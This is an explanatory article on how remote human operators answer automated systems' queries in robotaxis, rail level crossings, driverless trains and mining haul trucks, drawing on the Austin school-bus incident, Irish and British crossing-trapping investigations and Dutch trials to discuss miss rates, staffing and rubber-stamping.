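# Remote operators confirming an automated system's questions in rail, mining and surgery: error rates, staffing and rubber-stamping

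## What is a remote confirmation, and what can go wrong with one?

A remote confirmation is a person's answer that lets an automated machine continue after it has stopped and sent a question. Driverless trains, haul trucks in mines, surgical robots and robotaxis can all encounter scenes their software cannot interpret, such as an unknown object on a track. In one common design, the machine stops and sends a query to a remote operator, a person who supervises, advises or controls it through cameras and a data link. The machine then waits in a safe hold, usually standing still, until the operator replies.

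The design relies on the operator seeing something the software could not. An operator who looks carelessly or has a poor picture can send the machine into the hazard that made it stop.

### The Austin school bus

The example with the fullest public record involves a robotaxi rather than a train, a mining truck or a surgical robot. It is useful because the exact question and answer are public. The account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

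At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. It was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent a remote operator the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the operator, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

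The preliminary report does not give a probable cause or say what the operator saw, or for how long. No final report has appeared, and the board's page still carried the preliminary text in September 2026. When the investigation opened in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said it would likely take 12 to 14 months. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimated 12 to 24 months for the final report and warned against guessing the cause before then (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

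The incident was one of a series. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo issued a software fix in November 2025 and a formal recall in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened a query on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. The number of those incidents that involved a remote operator is not public.

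### Driving, assisting and supervising

The NTSB classes the Novi operator's exchange with the car as remote assistance, which the engineering body SAE International defines as information or advice that a remote person gives to a driverless vehicle. The operator did not steer the car. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over the link. In supervision, the person watches the machine as it works and steps in on their own judgement, whether or not the machine has sent a request.

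A supervisor has to watch for problems, and so can catch a hazard that the software has missed. An operator who only assists relies on the software to detect the problem and send a query, which it won't do if it misreads the scene with high confidence.

Real services mix these roles. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven US companies about their remote operators. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its operators only give advice and cannot steer, brake or accelerate (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla replied that, as a last resort, an operator can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Zoox's operators monitor the company's fleet, which is close to supervision, but give guidance only after a vehicle requests it. Waymo's operators do not monitor vehicles continuously. They answer one query, then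 return to a pool to wait for another, which may come from a different car.

Some critics think the distinction between assisting and driving makes the companies look better than they should. Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though he granted that they are not full teleoperators. The Austin case gives his view some support, because the operator in Michigan never touched the controls but gave a one-word answer immediately before the car made an illegal manoeuvre.

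### The six parts of a confirmation

Any confirmation has six parts: the trigger, the safe hold, the wording of the question, the evidence shown to the operator, the answer, and what the machine does with the answer. A mistake can occur in any of them.

The trigger is the condition that makes the software send a query. The phone-a-friend comparison in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) suggests that the car is stuck, but Waymo's later letter to Markey describes a broader trigger. In it, the company's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that a car sends a query when extra context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if the software could confidently proceed. It is unclear what triggered the Austin query. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars prompted it. The NTSB gives the order of events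 but does not say that the passing cars caused the query.

In Austin, the safe hold left a car standing in a traffic lane, and standing still is not always the safe choice. If no operator responds, Aurora's truck carries out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A hold can also end before anyone answers. Waymo's software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and McNamara wrote that it resolves the vast majority of its queries before an operator replies.

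The Austin question combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An operator who mistook it for another kind of bus and one who thought its lights were off would both have answered "No", so the answer alone does not show which mistake was made. The wording also determined which answer would release the car, in this case "No". If the question had been "is it safe to pass?", the releasing answer would have been "yes", as it is when a railway operator confirms that a level crossing is clear. At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, the system can propose a driving choice that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the operator approves it. This requires the operator to judge a plan rather than describe a scene.

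The public record of the Austin case does not include what the operator was shown. It might have been live video, a still image or a few seconds of recording, with the lights large in the frame or barely visible. Zoox, for comparison, says its tool shows operators what the vehicle's software detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do. Markey's staff suggested that a slow connection might have given the Austin operator outdated information. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The operator was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so an ordinary delay of that size is a poor explanation. A frozen or badly timed image would be a better explanation, but there is no public evidence of either.

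The answer was one word. Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that operators generally answer "multiple-choice questions" from the vehicle. It matters whether "cannot tell" was among the choices in Austin, because an operator without that option has to answer yes or no even when unsure. Waymo has not published the list of choices. It says that operators reply within seconds on average, and that it measures them on correctness and handling time.

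### How an answer can remove caution

The wrong answer in the Austin case was serious because the car had already stopped, as the law required, before the operator replied. A "yes" would have given it a reason to stay there, but the "No" removed the apparent reason for stopping. An error of this kind can make a machine act less cautiously than it did while waiting for the answer.

The companies say their software rejects unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, concluded that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The doubt seems fair, though it applies more to some kinds of advice than others. When an operator suggests a path around an obstacle, the vehicle can compare the path with what its sensors detect. McNamara gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. An operator's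 answer about a flashing light is harder to check, because the software would have had little need to ask if it could tell whether the signals were active. A collision check would also have found no obstacle in an open lane beside the bus, even if children were about to cross.

The Austin car might have driven past the school bus even with no operator involved. Waymo says its cars can proceed without an answer, and the December recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. The "No" came before the release, but the NTSB has not yet said how much weight the software gave it.

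Designers can also make the system rely less on the operator's answer. When a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts an operator, who can confirm that one took place, but Waymo designs the car to pull over with or without that confirmation.

### Four outcomes

Each answered query has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the hazard is real and whether the operator lets the machine continue.

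| | The hazard is real | There is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Operator lets the machine continue | False release | Correct release |
| Operator keeps the machine waiting | Correct hold | False hold |

The Austin case was a false release because the operator answered "No" while the signals were active, which let the car go. If the lights had been off and the arms folded, "No" would have been a correct release and "Yes" would have been a false hold, leaving the car blocking its lane unnecessarily. False holds are less alarming, but they cause delays, and an organisation that counts only delays will push its operators towards releasing.

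The miss rate is the share of real hazards that the operator releases. In the table, it is the number of false releases divided by the sum of false releases and correct holds. Prevalence is the share of all queries in which the hazard is real. When prevalence is low, an operator can answer most queries correctly and still have a high miss rate. For example, an operator who releases all of 1,000 queries, 10 of which involve a real hazard, is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every hazard.

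For robotaxis, nobody outside the companies can calculate either number. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene, so the false release in Austin is one known case out of an unknown number of queries. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, more safely than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. Neither claim separates the encounters in which an operator answered a query from those in which the car acted alone.

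Rubber-stamping means approving without an inspection that could have led to a refusal. When prevalence is low, most rubber-stamped approvals will be correct releases, which is one reason the habit can go unnoticed. An operator who carefully studies a blurred image can still produce a false release. The Austin operator may have rubber-stamped the query, misread the question or worked from a picture in which the lights did not show. These faults call for different remedies, and the preliminary report does not give enough information to tell which occurred.

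### Rail, mines and operating theatres

The same six parts appear in all three sectors, but who answers and how much they oversee differ. On a railway, the person answering is usually a signaller or controller, who may be responsible for several level crossings or a long stretch of line. In a mine, control room staff answer for a fleet of haul trucks. In surgery, one surgeon answers for one robot and one patient, usually from a console in the same room, so "remote" refers more to working through a camera than to distance.

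Robotaxi fleets have fewer operators per vehicle. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. This figure is only a rough guide to workload, because the 70 include the specialists who deal with collisions and emergency services, and some of the fleet will be parked at any moment. Waymo keeps its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential.

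The time available for an answer varies as much as the staffing. A stopped haul truck can often wait for minutes, though the mine loses production and a queue forms behind the truck. A stopped train can also wait, but it soon delays others. A train at speed needs a long distance to brake, so the operator has to determine whether a crossing is clear well before the train reaches it. A surgical robot can hold its instruments still immediately, but waiting is also risky because the patient remains under anaesthetic and may be bleeding.

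A false release on the railway can cause a train to hit a car or a person on a crossing, and can endanger the train's passengers too. Mines keep the public out, but workers on foot and people in light vehicles can be hit by trucks that may weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. In surgery, the harm is to a single patient, and the surgeon may be unable to undo a cut in the wrong place. It is much harder to establish how often such errors cause harm. The best published evidence on operators' answers comes from railway level crossings, and the evidence from mines and operating theatres is more limited.

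## How do railway operators confirm that a crossing or a track is clear?

At many level crossings, where a road crosses a railway, barriers block the full width of the road on both sides of the tracks. An operator in a distant control room then checks by camera that nobody is caught between the barriers before a train arrives.

No software checks the scene at these camera crossings. The Austin car's software had at least detected a bus and sent a question about it, whereas a crossing operator gets the same request for every train, whether the crossing is empty or someone is standing on it. The errors therefore come from human checking alone. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, cannot explain them because the operator gets no suggestion.

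### From the alarm to the signal

The procedure below comes from *Person entrapped in lowered CCTV level crossing, Ashfield, Offaly, 24th May 2020* (2021), a report by Ireland's Railway Accident Investigation Unit (RAIU). It applies at a control centre in Athlone that runs 85 camera crossings. Each operator there looks after 13 to 17 crossings, and each crossing has its own monitor with a touchscreen below it.

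1. An approaching train triggers the sequence. A picture of the crossing comes up on the monitor, yellow lights show at the roadside and an alarm sounds there.
2. The road lights start to flash red. The entrance barriers come down, and the exit barriers begin to follow five seconds later.
3. Once all four barriers are down, the roadside alarm stops and another alarm sounds at the touchscreen. This is the operator's cue to check the crossing.
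4. The operator inspects the picture for people, vehicles and any other obstruction.
5. If the crossing is clear, the operator presses two "Crossing Clear" buttons, in either order and within ten seconds of each other.
6. The signals protecting the crossing can now change from red to proceed. At some crossings away from stations, the operator has to press a further button to request this.
7. Once the signals have changed, the monitor normally goes blank.

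An operator can press both buttons without inspecting the picture, and the system will accept the answer. The RAIU later asked the railway to consider a delay between the two presses. The blank monitor also removes the easiest way to notice a mistake.

An operator who spots someone on the crossing before confirming that it is clear can stop the sequence and raise the barriers. After confirming, the operator has to press "Emergency Alert", which turns the signals back to red, and then wait, generally for four minutes, before the barriers can rise. The wait allows for a train that is already too close to stop.

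### Ashfield, 24 May 2020

Shortly before 12:14 on a clear, sunny day, a child was playing with a bicycle on the Ashfield crossing in County Offaly, with two adults close by. A passenger train from Galway to Dublin triggered the barriers at 12:14:00. One of the adults, a woman, moved the bicycle and went to help the child. She and the child were still inside when the barriers finished closing at 12:14:25.

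Two seconds later, the operator in Athlone pressed the "Crossing Clear" buttons, then requested the signals a second after that. All of them showed proceed by 12:14:31. The woman then lifted the child over a barrier to the other adult but stayed inside the crossing.

The operator said they had not seen anyone. A still image from when the operator pressed the button makes this believable, because the woman and child are hard to pick out in the shadow of a dark-painted house. In the moving footage, however, the RAIU found their movements clearly visible. The supervisor at Athlone also thought the woman was visible before the operator cleared the crossing, while a district manager called the mistake understandable. All of them knew there was someone to find, which makes a person much easier to spot.

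The two-second gap does not show how long the operator looked. The picture came up when the train triggered the sequence, so a careful operator could have watched the barriers come down and then answered immediately. However, people would have been in view, moving around on the crossing, for about 25 seconds. It seems more likely that the operator either rubber-stamped the query after too brief a glance or looked at the picture without taking it in. The report does not contain enough evidence to determine which happened.

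Heavy workload is a poor explanation. The operator had 17 crossings, and operators at Athlone normally handle 160 to 200 crossing operations a day. But the pandemic had reduced the timetable, and traffic that day was "very light". The RAIU gives the time since the operator's previous crossing as seven minutes in one passage and almost 14 in another. Either would have left plenty of time for a check that takes seconds. The railway also ruled out fatigue from the roster.

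The operator had been doing the job since 2007. At their last formal assessment, in December 2019, an assessor watched them operate several crossings, recorded that they checked their own work, and did not ask for any improvements.

The train took more than four minutes to reach the crossing, and the operator learned before it arrived that someone was there. At 12:14:56 the woman rang from the crossing telephone to say she was caught inside. The instructions called for "Emergency Alert", but the operator instead tried to raise the barriers, holding the button for 17 seconds. They did not move because the signals were already at proceed. The operator then cancelled the signals, told the woman about the four-minute wait and asked her to step in beside a barrier machine, the striped box that houses the barrier's equipment.

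If the operator had left the signals at red, the train would have had to stop. The operator requested the signals again at 12:16:25, cancelled them four seconds later and requested them once more at 12:18:12. Meanwhile, a colleague had telephoned the signaller in Dublin. The colleague said that the woman was next to the barrier box but "out of the crossing", and the signaller concluded that nobody was inside. The colleague had assumed that the operator would not clear the signals with someone there. The train went through at 12:18:50 while the woman stood behind the barrier machine, and she was unhurt.

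The operator had therefore released the train once without seeing anyone, and again after speaking to the trapped person. A better picture or slower buttons might have prevented the first mistake, but would not have prevented the second. The operator knew "Emergency Alert" was the right button and could not explain why they had kept cancelling and requesting the signals. The RAIU thought the operator had probably wanted time to think, and that things got worse when the barriers did not rise. It asked the railway to assess the cancel and request buttons, which exist only at crossings of this type, and to remove them if the risk was too high.

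The full story took days to come out. The operator reported within minutes that someone had been inside the barriers, but did not mention having cleared the signals again. A district manager who watched the footage that afternoon realised that the train had passed while the woman was inside the barriers, but his manager did not learn this until 28 May. The railway opened its investigation the next day. If staff can leave out part of an incident that cameras recorded, counts of false releases that rely on their reports are probably too low.

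### Eleven similar cases

The RAIU reviewed eleven other cases since 2017 in which an operator declared an Irish camera crossing clear with someone inside the barriers.

| Date | Crossing | When the operator noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2017 | Sydney Parade | Never | Train passed; driver reported it |
| 31 October 2017 | Lansdowne Road | After pressing | Operator used "Emergency Alert" |
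| 1 February 2018 | Sydney Parade | Never | Train passed; driver reported it |
| 17 February 2018 | Sydney Parade | Two seconds after pressing | Train did not enter the crossing |
| 30 May 2018 | Serpentine Avenue | While pressing | Train did not enter the crossing |
| 13 August 2018 | Ahane | After pressing | Train stopped about 30 metres away |
| 3 December 2018 | Sydney Parade | Never | Train passed; driver saw nobody either |
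| 11 December 2018 | Serpentine Avenue | Never | Train passed; driver reported it |
| 12 March 2019 | Lansdowne Road | Never | Train passed; driver reported it |
| 13 June 2019 | Serpentine Avenue | Never | Train passed; driver reported it |
| 21 July 2020 | Knockcroghery | Never | Train passed; driver reported it |

In seven cases the operator never saw the person. In the other four, the operator noticed the person only when pressing the buttons or afterwards. At Lansdowne Road in 2017, the operator had already turned to another crossing when he noticed a slight movement, which came from someone with a buggy. At Ahane, in County Kerry, two people had been sitting under an exit barrier as it came down. The operator cancelled the signals in front of the approaching train, but it could not stop in time and passed a red signal.

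The RAIU took the four late sightings as a sign that the operators may not have checked for long enough before they pressed. That is plausible, but movement also seems to matter, since it drew the operator's attention in at least three of the four cases. In seven of the eleven cases, the trapped person had taken refuge close to a barrier machine. Getting out of the train's way and keeping still is sensible, but it makes a person harder to see. A busy operator may look at the monitor only after the person has stopped moving.

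These cases cannot give a miss rate because all eleven are errors, and the list leaves out the people whom operators spotted in time. One of them does appear in the account of 3 December 2018. Two minutes after the undetected case at Sydney Parade, four passengers from the same train ran onto the crossing as the barriers were coming down again, and the last one fell. The operator stopped the barriers and the passenger got out.

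The number of errors is uncertain too, because there may have been other cases that nobody noticed. In six of the seven unseen cases, the railway knew about the person because the train driver reported them. It learned of the seventh only because of the passenger who fell two minutes later.

Seven of the eleven cases happened at two Dublin crossings, Sydney Parade and Serpentine Avenue. The camera views there may be worse than elsewhere, or there may be more pedestrians and trains. The RAIU recommended a review of both.

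The railway's own investigators focused on the pedestrians. Between 2017 and 2020 they recommended seven times that the railway look into signs warning people not to enter once the lights and bells had started. The railway was still putting up the signs when the RAIU published its report in May 2021. After the Knockcroghery case, the railway also told operators to take extra care if they reached the touchscreen after the barriers had come down.

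### Why signallers miss people in the picture

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) describes the same error in Britain. It studied decisions by signallers, the staff who control train movements, in situations where little or no equipment would catch a mistake. One of its five categories was people trapped at camera crossings. The others included giving a road user permission to cross when a train was coming, and sending a train into a section of line that was closed for track workers.

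The investigators used 20 of the branch's own reports going back to 2005, 19 railway industry reports from 2014 to 2018, and 298 incidents from the daily logs of Network Rail, which runs Britain's national rail infrastructure. They coded the causes given in the 39 reports, and observed and interviewed signallers at four locations.

The breakdown by type of signal box covers 333 incidents, including 64 trappings between 2014 and 2018, or about 13 a year. As in Ireland, trappings include only cases in which the signaller had cleared the signals while someone was inside the crossing. The RAIB did not have reliable figures for the number of crossings supervised from each location, so the 64 are a count of known false releases, not an error rate. Only one came from an old lever-operated signal box, but few of those boxes control camera crossings, so this does not show that levers are safer than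 screens.

None of the branch's own 20 reports was about a trapping. The branch therefore based its explanation of why signallers miss people on industry reports, interviews and what is known about human vision. No British reconstruction as detailed as the one of Ashfield supports that explanation.

One cause is the picture, which depends on the camera angle, the size and clarity of the screen, rain and sunlight. Camera angles vary considerably between crossings, despite a Network Rail standard. At Enfield Lock in north London, a pedestrian walked into a corner of the crossing in August 2015 and stayed there while two trains passed. Three weeks later, a train driver reported someone else inside the barriers. Industry investigators noted both times that the pedestrian's clothing did not stand out in the picture, and they raised problems with image quality.

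British signallers do not normally have to watch the barriers come down, although local instructions require it at some crossings. They may be setting a route or dealing with another crossing, and look at the monitor only when the barriers have closed, which makes the check harder. The RAIB suggested that this could lead to change blindness, in which people fail to notice a change because they did not see it happen. A signaller who did not see a pedestrian step onto the crossing would not know to look for them, and the still scene may look much like an empty crossing.

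Signallers learn to scan the picture in a figure of eight. Some experienced signallers also pause at set points to check for movement, and pay special attention to blind spots and places where people hide. The RAIB found that Network Rail's training did not take enough account of this knowledge. A new signaller could therefore follow the procedure without knowing where people tend to stand at a particular crossing.

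The sequence should clear the signals before they come into the driver's view, so a signaller who takes too long to check the crossing can make a train brake. Long closures also disrupt the local community, and signallers have to weigh this against the needs of the trains.

A British signaller may also be routing trains, answering the telephone and arranging protection for track workers. Some locations have moved crossings to a separate desk with its own signaller. Signallers told the RAIB that this reduced their workload, but left them with less control and more coordination to do. The Irish cases suggest that a dedicated desk is not enough to prevent errors. Athlone's operators specialise in crossings, yet one still missed two people at Ashfield on a quiet day.

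The railway's investigations mostly treated such errors as personal failings. Across all five categories, 15 of the 19 industry reports described the signaller's behaviour as a slip or lapse. All 19 recommended some retraining, monitoring or development of the signaller, but only eight also made recommendations about wider matters such as equipment or staffing. Retraining may improve a signaller's scanning, but it doesn't change the picture they have to check or the time pressure they work under.

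### Crossings with obstacle detectors

One person can handle only a limited number of camera crossings. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, larger signalling centres therefore needed equipment that could check a crossing automatically. Many British crossings now have radar devices that scan the space between the barriers. If they find nothing, the train can proceed without anyone looking at a picture. TransportXtra's *New level crossings ‘don’t work in snow’* (2018) reported that Network Rail had installed obstacle detectors at 93 crossings by February 2018.

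At a camera crossing, the signaller checks for every train and nearly always confirms that the crossing is clear, whereas at a crossing with a detector, the signaller checks only when the equipment cannot confirm this. These checks are rarer, and a larger share of them should involve a real obstacle.

False detections reduce that share. TransportXtra reported that the scanners could not tell roadside slush from real obstacles, which made parts of the network more prone to disruption in snow. Rail Engineer says a detector has to cope with things such as fog, falling snow and windblown paper or cardboard. After several alarms caused by slush, a signaller could come to expect slush the next time, when the obstacle might be a person.

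If the detector misses someone, the signaller receives no query and the signals clear as if the crossing were empty. A camera operator who fails to look leaves the crossing equally unprotected, but at least had the chance to see the person. Automatic detection removes that chance, but it also avoids lapses caused by an operator getting bored or turning to another screen.

When the detector reports an obstacle, British signallers follow module TS9 of the railway's Rule Book. According to a case study by CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for railway staff, the headings in clause 7 cover a detected obstacle, failed equipment, trains passing the protecting signal at red, and the appointment of an attendant, who takes charge at the crossing. The case study followed a complaint that signallers at Ferrybridge had received no training on their new detector crossings and were learning to respond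 to alarms by trial and error.

Network Rail replied that it had produced a briefing document in February 2017. It nevertheless reissued the document, briefed the signallers again and added the material to the signal box's training plan. It also offered the signallers visits to a crossing, and a handful accepted.

The complaint also mentioned screens that froze. A signaller with a frozen screen cannot tell whether the road lights are working and cannot operate the barriers. Signallers had no written instructions for this. Network Rail found records of three such failures in September and October 2018, which it blamed on a power supply. It then told signallers that if the screen freezes and they cannot read the indications, they must not authorise any train over the crossing until an attendant has taken duty. Signallers must therefore treat the crossing as unsafe when they cannot tell whether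 it is safe. Sending an attendant is slow but does not depend on the equipment that failed.

Public sources explain the rule for a frozen screen more clearly than the rule for a reported obstacle. CIRAS names the relevant clause but does not reproduce its steps, so its case study does not show whether a signaller may overrule the detector without someone at the crossing. This matters because some crossings have a detector instead of cameras, and signallers there cannot see whether a detected object is slush or a child.

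A signaller can move a train without the detector's clearance by authorising the driver by radio to pass the protecting signal at red. The RAIB describes how this went wrong in August 2015 at Tinsley's crossing in Lincolnshire, which has an obstacle detector. A signalling failure kept the protecting signal at red, although the crossing was otherwise working normally. The signaller had to lower the barriers before letting a train through, but overlooked this while preoccupied with another crossing about two miles further on. A passenger train passed over Tinsley's before the barriers were fully down. A car approaching the crossing had stopped at the flashing lights.

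The incident at Tinsley's shows that the equipment protects a train only while the driver obeys the signals. Once a signaller gives permission by voice, safety depends on the signaller remembering every step. The incident is not evidence of how often signallers distrust the detector, because the signaller was not overruling a reported obstacle.

### Driverless trains that stop for an obstacle

A driverless train has to detect obstacles along its whole route. If it stops for something it cannot identify, it could in principle send a query to a remote supervisor. Two Dutch trials tested much of the technology for this, but in one the people were on the locomotive, and in the other the remote staff were there to drive the train if the automatic system could not.

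The earlier trial ran from 2020 to 2022. The infrastructure manager ProRail, the freight company Lineas and the manufacturer Alstom fitted a diesel shunting locomotive with automatic driving, cameras and radar. ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023) describes the tests at Oosterhout, a yard with no signals and about three commercial trains a week. The locomotive ran at up to 30 km/h, always with a driver on board.

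The system checked the track ahead, plus a margin of 1.5 metres, for obstacles before the locomotive moved off and throughout the journey. It detected people at about 300 metres and recognised them as people at about 250. At 30 km/h the locomotive takes half a minute to cover 250 metres, which leaves plenty of room to stop.

ProRail reports "very limited" false detections and no missed people, cars or wagons within the sensors' field of view. Nobody had to use the emergency button. The results are hard to generalise because the project was not designed to collect statistics on detection, and the system had learned to recognise only the types of obstacle used in the tests. Overhanging grass and low sun caused problems, and the sensors could not see around curves.

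In heavy fog on the final demonstration day, the system detected objects that people could not see. This weakens the case for using a remote supervisor as the final check. If a train stops in fog because its radar has found something, an operator looking at an ordinary camera picture may see only empty track. An operator who then released the train would be overruling the radar on the basis of a less reliable view.

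The operator on the locomotive did confirm some steps. The locomotive stopped short of a wagon and waited for the operator's approval before the final approach. After coupling, it waited until the operator pressed a "coupling confirmed" button, then reversed. These requests are easier to answer than a query about an unknown object from a train many miles away, because they came at planned points and the operator was on board. ProRail expects automatic checks to replace such confirmations in future systems.

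Points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, were a bigger obstacle to driverless running. A driver has to check the blade, the moving part. The system could not do this accurately enough, so it used the position of a flag or lever on the point mechanism instead. In one set of tests it detected that position in 95 per cent of cases at 120 to 150 metres and 99 per cent at 50 to 70 metres. Even a perfect reading of the flag would be only indirect evidence of the blade's position. A remote supervisor would have the same problem if the picture showed the flag clearly but not the blade. ProRail concluded against driverless operation in yards without signals and recommended that further research move to a yard with signals and automatic train protection.

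The more recent trial, described in *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026), ran a Dutch passenger train without passengers on the main line between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train completed 49 autonomous runs among ordinary traffic, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. A safety driver and test staff were on board for every run. Operators at a centre in Utrecht could monitor the train and take over the driving if the automatic system lost the conditions it needed or someone had to intervene.

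The train slowed down when it detected a person close to a platform edge, and tests at a standstill showed that it would stop for a person on or very near the track. If the sensors developed a fault, the train braked and stayed stopped until they recovered.

The system's false detections were mainly people standing behind the safety line on a platform, and trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. The obstacles it missed were mostly distant or in crowded scenes, and it detected the most relevant ones in the test scenarios. Braakman and colleagues call the false detections mostly conservative because they make the train more cautious. They are conservative about collision risk, but they also cause delays on a busy line. Their summary gives no totals for false detections or interventions, so it does not show how much work a fleet of such trains would create for remote staff.

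A person could usually tell at a glance that a detection is false because the passenger is behind the safety line or the other train is on the next track. If a driverless service sent a query each time, its supervisors might spend much of their day approving these two harmless scenes. Like crossing operators, they would then see one safe picture after another and have to notice the rare one that is different.

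The system detected people at only 50 to 70 metres when tested in a shunting yard in daylight and good visibility. A train at the line's limit of 125 km/h covers 70 metres in about two seconds, which is too short for a supervisor to answer or for the train to stop. Remote confirmation could help when a train has already stopped or is moving slowly through a yard, but it could not make up for a short detection range on the main line.

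In the Utrecht fallback, a person drives remotely instead of giving a confirmation. This takes more skill and attention than pressing two buttons, and it depends more on the data link. Its advantage is that the person keeps watching the track after deciding to go on, whereas the crossing operator's monitor goes blank.

Braakman and colleagues are cautious about generalising from their results. Most runs took place in daylight, in dry or mildly wet weather, and under what they call "happy-flow" conditions, in which little goes wrong. They leave night-time, severe weather and equipment failures for future work. A train would probably need remote help most often in those conditions, and the remote operator's view may also be worst then.

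## How does a mine control room clear a stopped autonomous machine?

When a haul truck stops for an unidentified object, the control room operator faces the same question as with a driverless train, but a mine can usually send someone to look. The operator therefore relies less on cameras than a level-crossing operator does, and more on radio reports from people in the pit.

A stopped machine is most dangerous when it restarts. In the best-documented Australian case, two trucks drove off because staff had dealt with what they thought was a network fault, without anyone confirming that the way was clear.

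### How a truck moves, and why it stops

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022 at 1,070, 706 of them in Australia. Each truck follows roads that mine staff have mapped in a control system. The system assigns the truck a path and gives it permission to occupy the next stretch. Drivers of water carts, graders and light vehicles can see this stretch, called the permission line, on a screen in the cab. If one of these vehicles strays into it, the truck brakes.

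The truck also scans the road for objects the control system has no record of, such as a fallen rock. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes the company's scanner, a lidar that spins 600 times a minute and fires its 64 lasers more than a million times a second. Depending on what it detects, the truck may slow down, sound its horn or stop. Trucks also stop when they lose their network connection, slide out of their lane or receive an emergency stop signal.

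Many obstacle stops are false alarms. Jagath Samaraweera, a consultant at Caterpillar, recalled that when the company first bought its lidar, the trucks stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust. He did not say whether he meant one truck or a fleet, but even across a fleet that is a stop about every seven minutes, enough to make staff expect a false alarm, as slush can at a level crossing. Samaraweera says the trucks no longer slow down for dust, but he gives no figures for false stops or missed objects.

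Ruts are harder to handle because they are real features of the road. In Canada's oil sands, trucks could stop for ruts in soft, snowy roads and then get stuck. Caterpillar developed a way to detect ruts so that the trucks could drive through them. This saves someone a trip to the truck, but the software must distinguish ruts from rocks without a person's help.

Badly designed roads cause unnecessary stops too. According to E&MJ's *Optimizing Autonomous Haulage*, a road that is too narrow or a turn that is too tight can trigger a truck's safety systems. A person sent to look would find no obstacle to remove, and the next truck might stop in the same place.

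Water on the road causes the opposite problem, because the lidar may detect no obstacle even when the surface is too slippery to drive on. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incident summaries that Western Australia's mining regulator published on autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. Ten described a loss of traction on a wet road. In one, a truck slid, turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. A controller can slow the trucks after rain or heavy watering, but needs someone in the pit to report that the road is wet.

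### Who can restart a truck

Australian regulators leave much of the restart procedure to the mines. Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, said that mine operators must develop systems suited to their own circumstances, and that the regulator then audits those systems (quoted in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, Australia's Mining Monthly). Peter O'Loughlin, a senior inspector in Western Australia, has also argued against prescriptive rules. The mine's procedures and the maker's system therefore determine whether a controller may clear an obstacle stop without sending anyone to the machine.

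Details in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* and in Burgess-Limerick and colleagues' account of control rooms suggest how a stop for a suspected rock might go. The truck brakes and goes into what some systems call exception mode. The controller can see the truck's position and status but has no direct information about the road surface, so has to ask someone in the pit. Someone has to suspend the truck before that person walks up to it, because a truck in exception mode can drive off by itself once the cause of the stop disappears. Lights on the truck show which mode it is in. After the person has removed the rock, or found none, and moved away, the controller can put the truck back to work. The truck sounds its horn twice before moving forward.

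Restarting Caterpillar's autonomous trucks after an emergency stop takes two steps. Everyone working in the autonomous area carries a transmitter that can stop all trucks within range, even if the main network is down. Pressing the clear button afterwards only allows a truck to receive a new assignment, which has to come through MineStar, Caterpillar's fleet software. A single press therefore cannot set a truck moving, as a single mistaken answer can in other systems. An ordinary obstacle stop may need fewer steps.

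Controllers do override trucks remotely in at least one situation. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, found in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* that trucks at a mine in Western Australia still tipped their loads on red lights after automation. When a truck failed to complete its assignment, mine control had to tip the load remotely, and the controller was supposed to check the light first. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues class this as an input error, but it could equally be a false release by a controller who had not checked the light. The quoted passage does not include the number of such errors or how the controllers viewed the lights.

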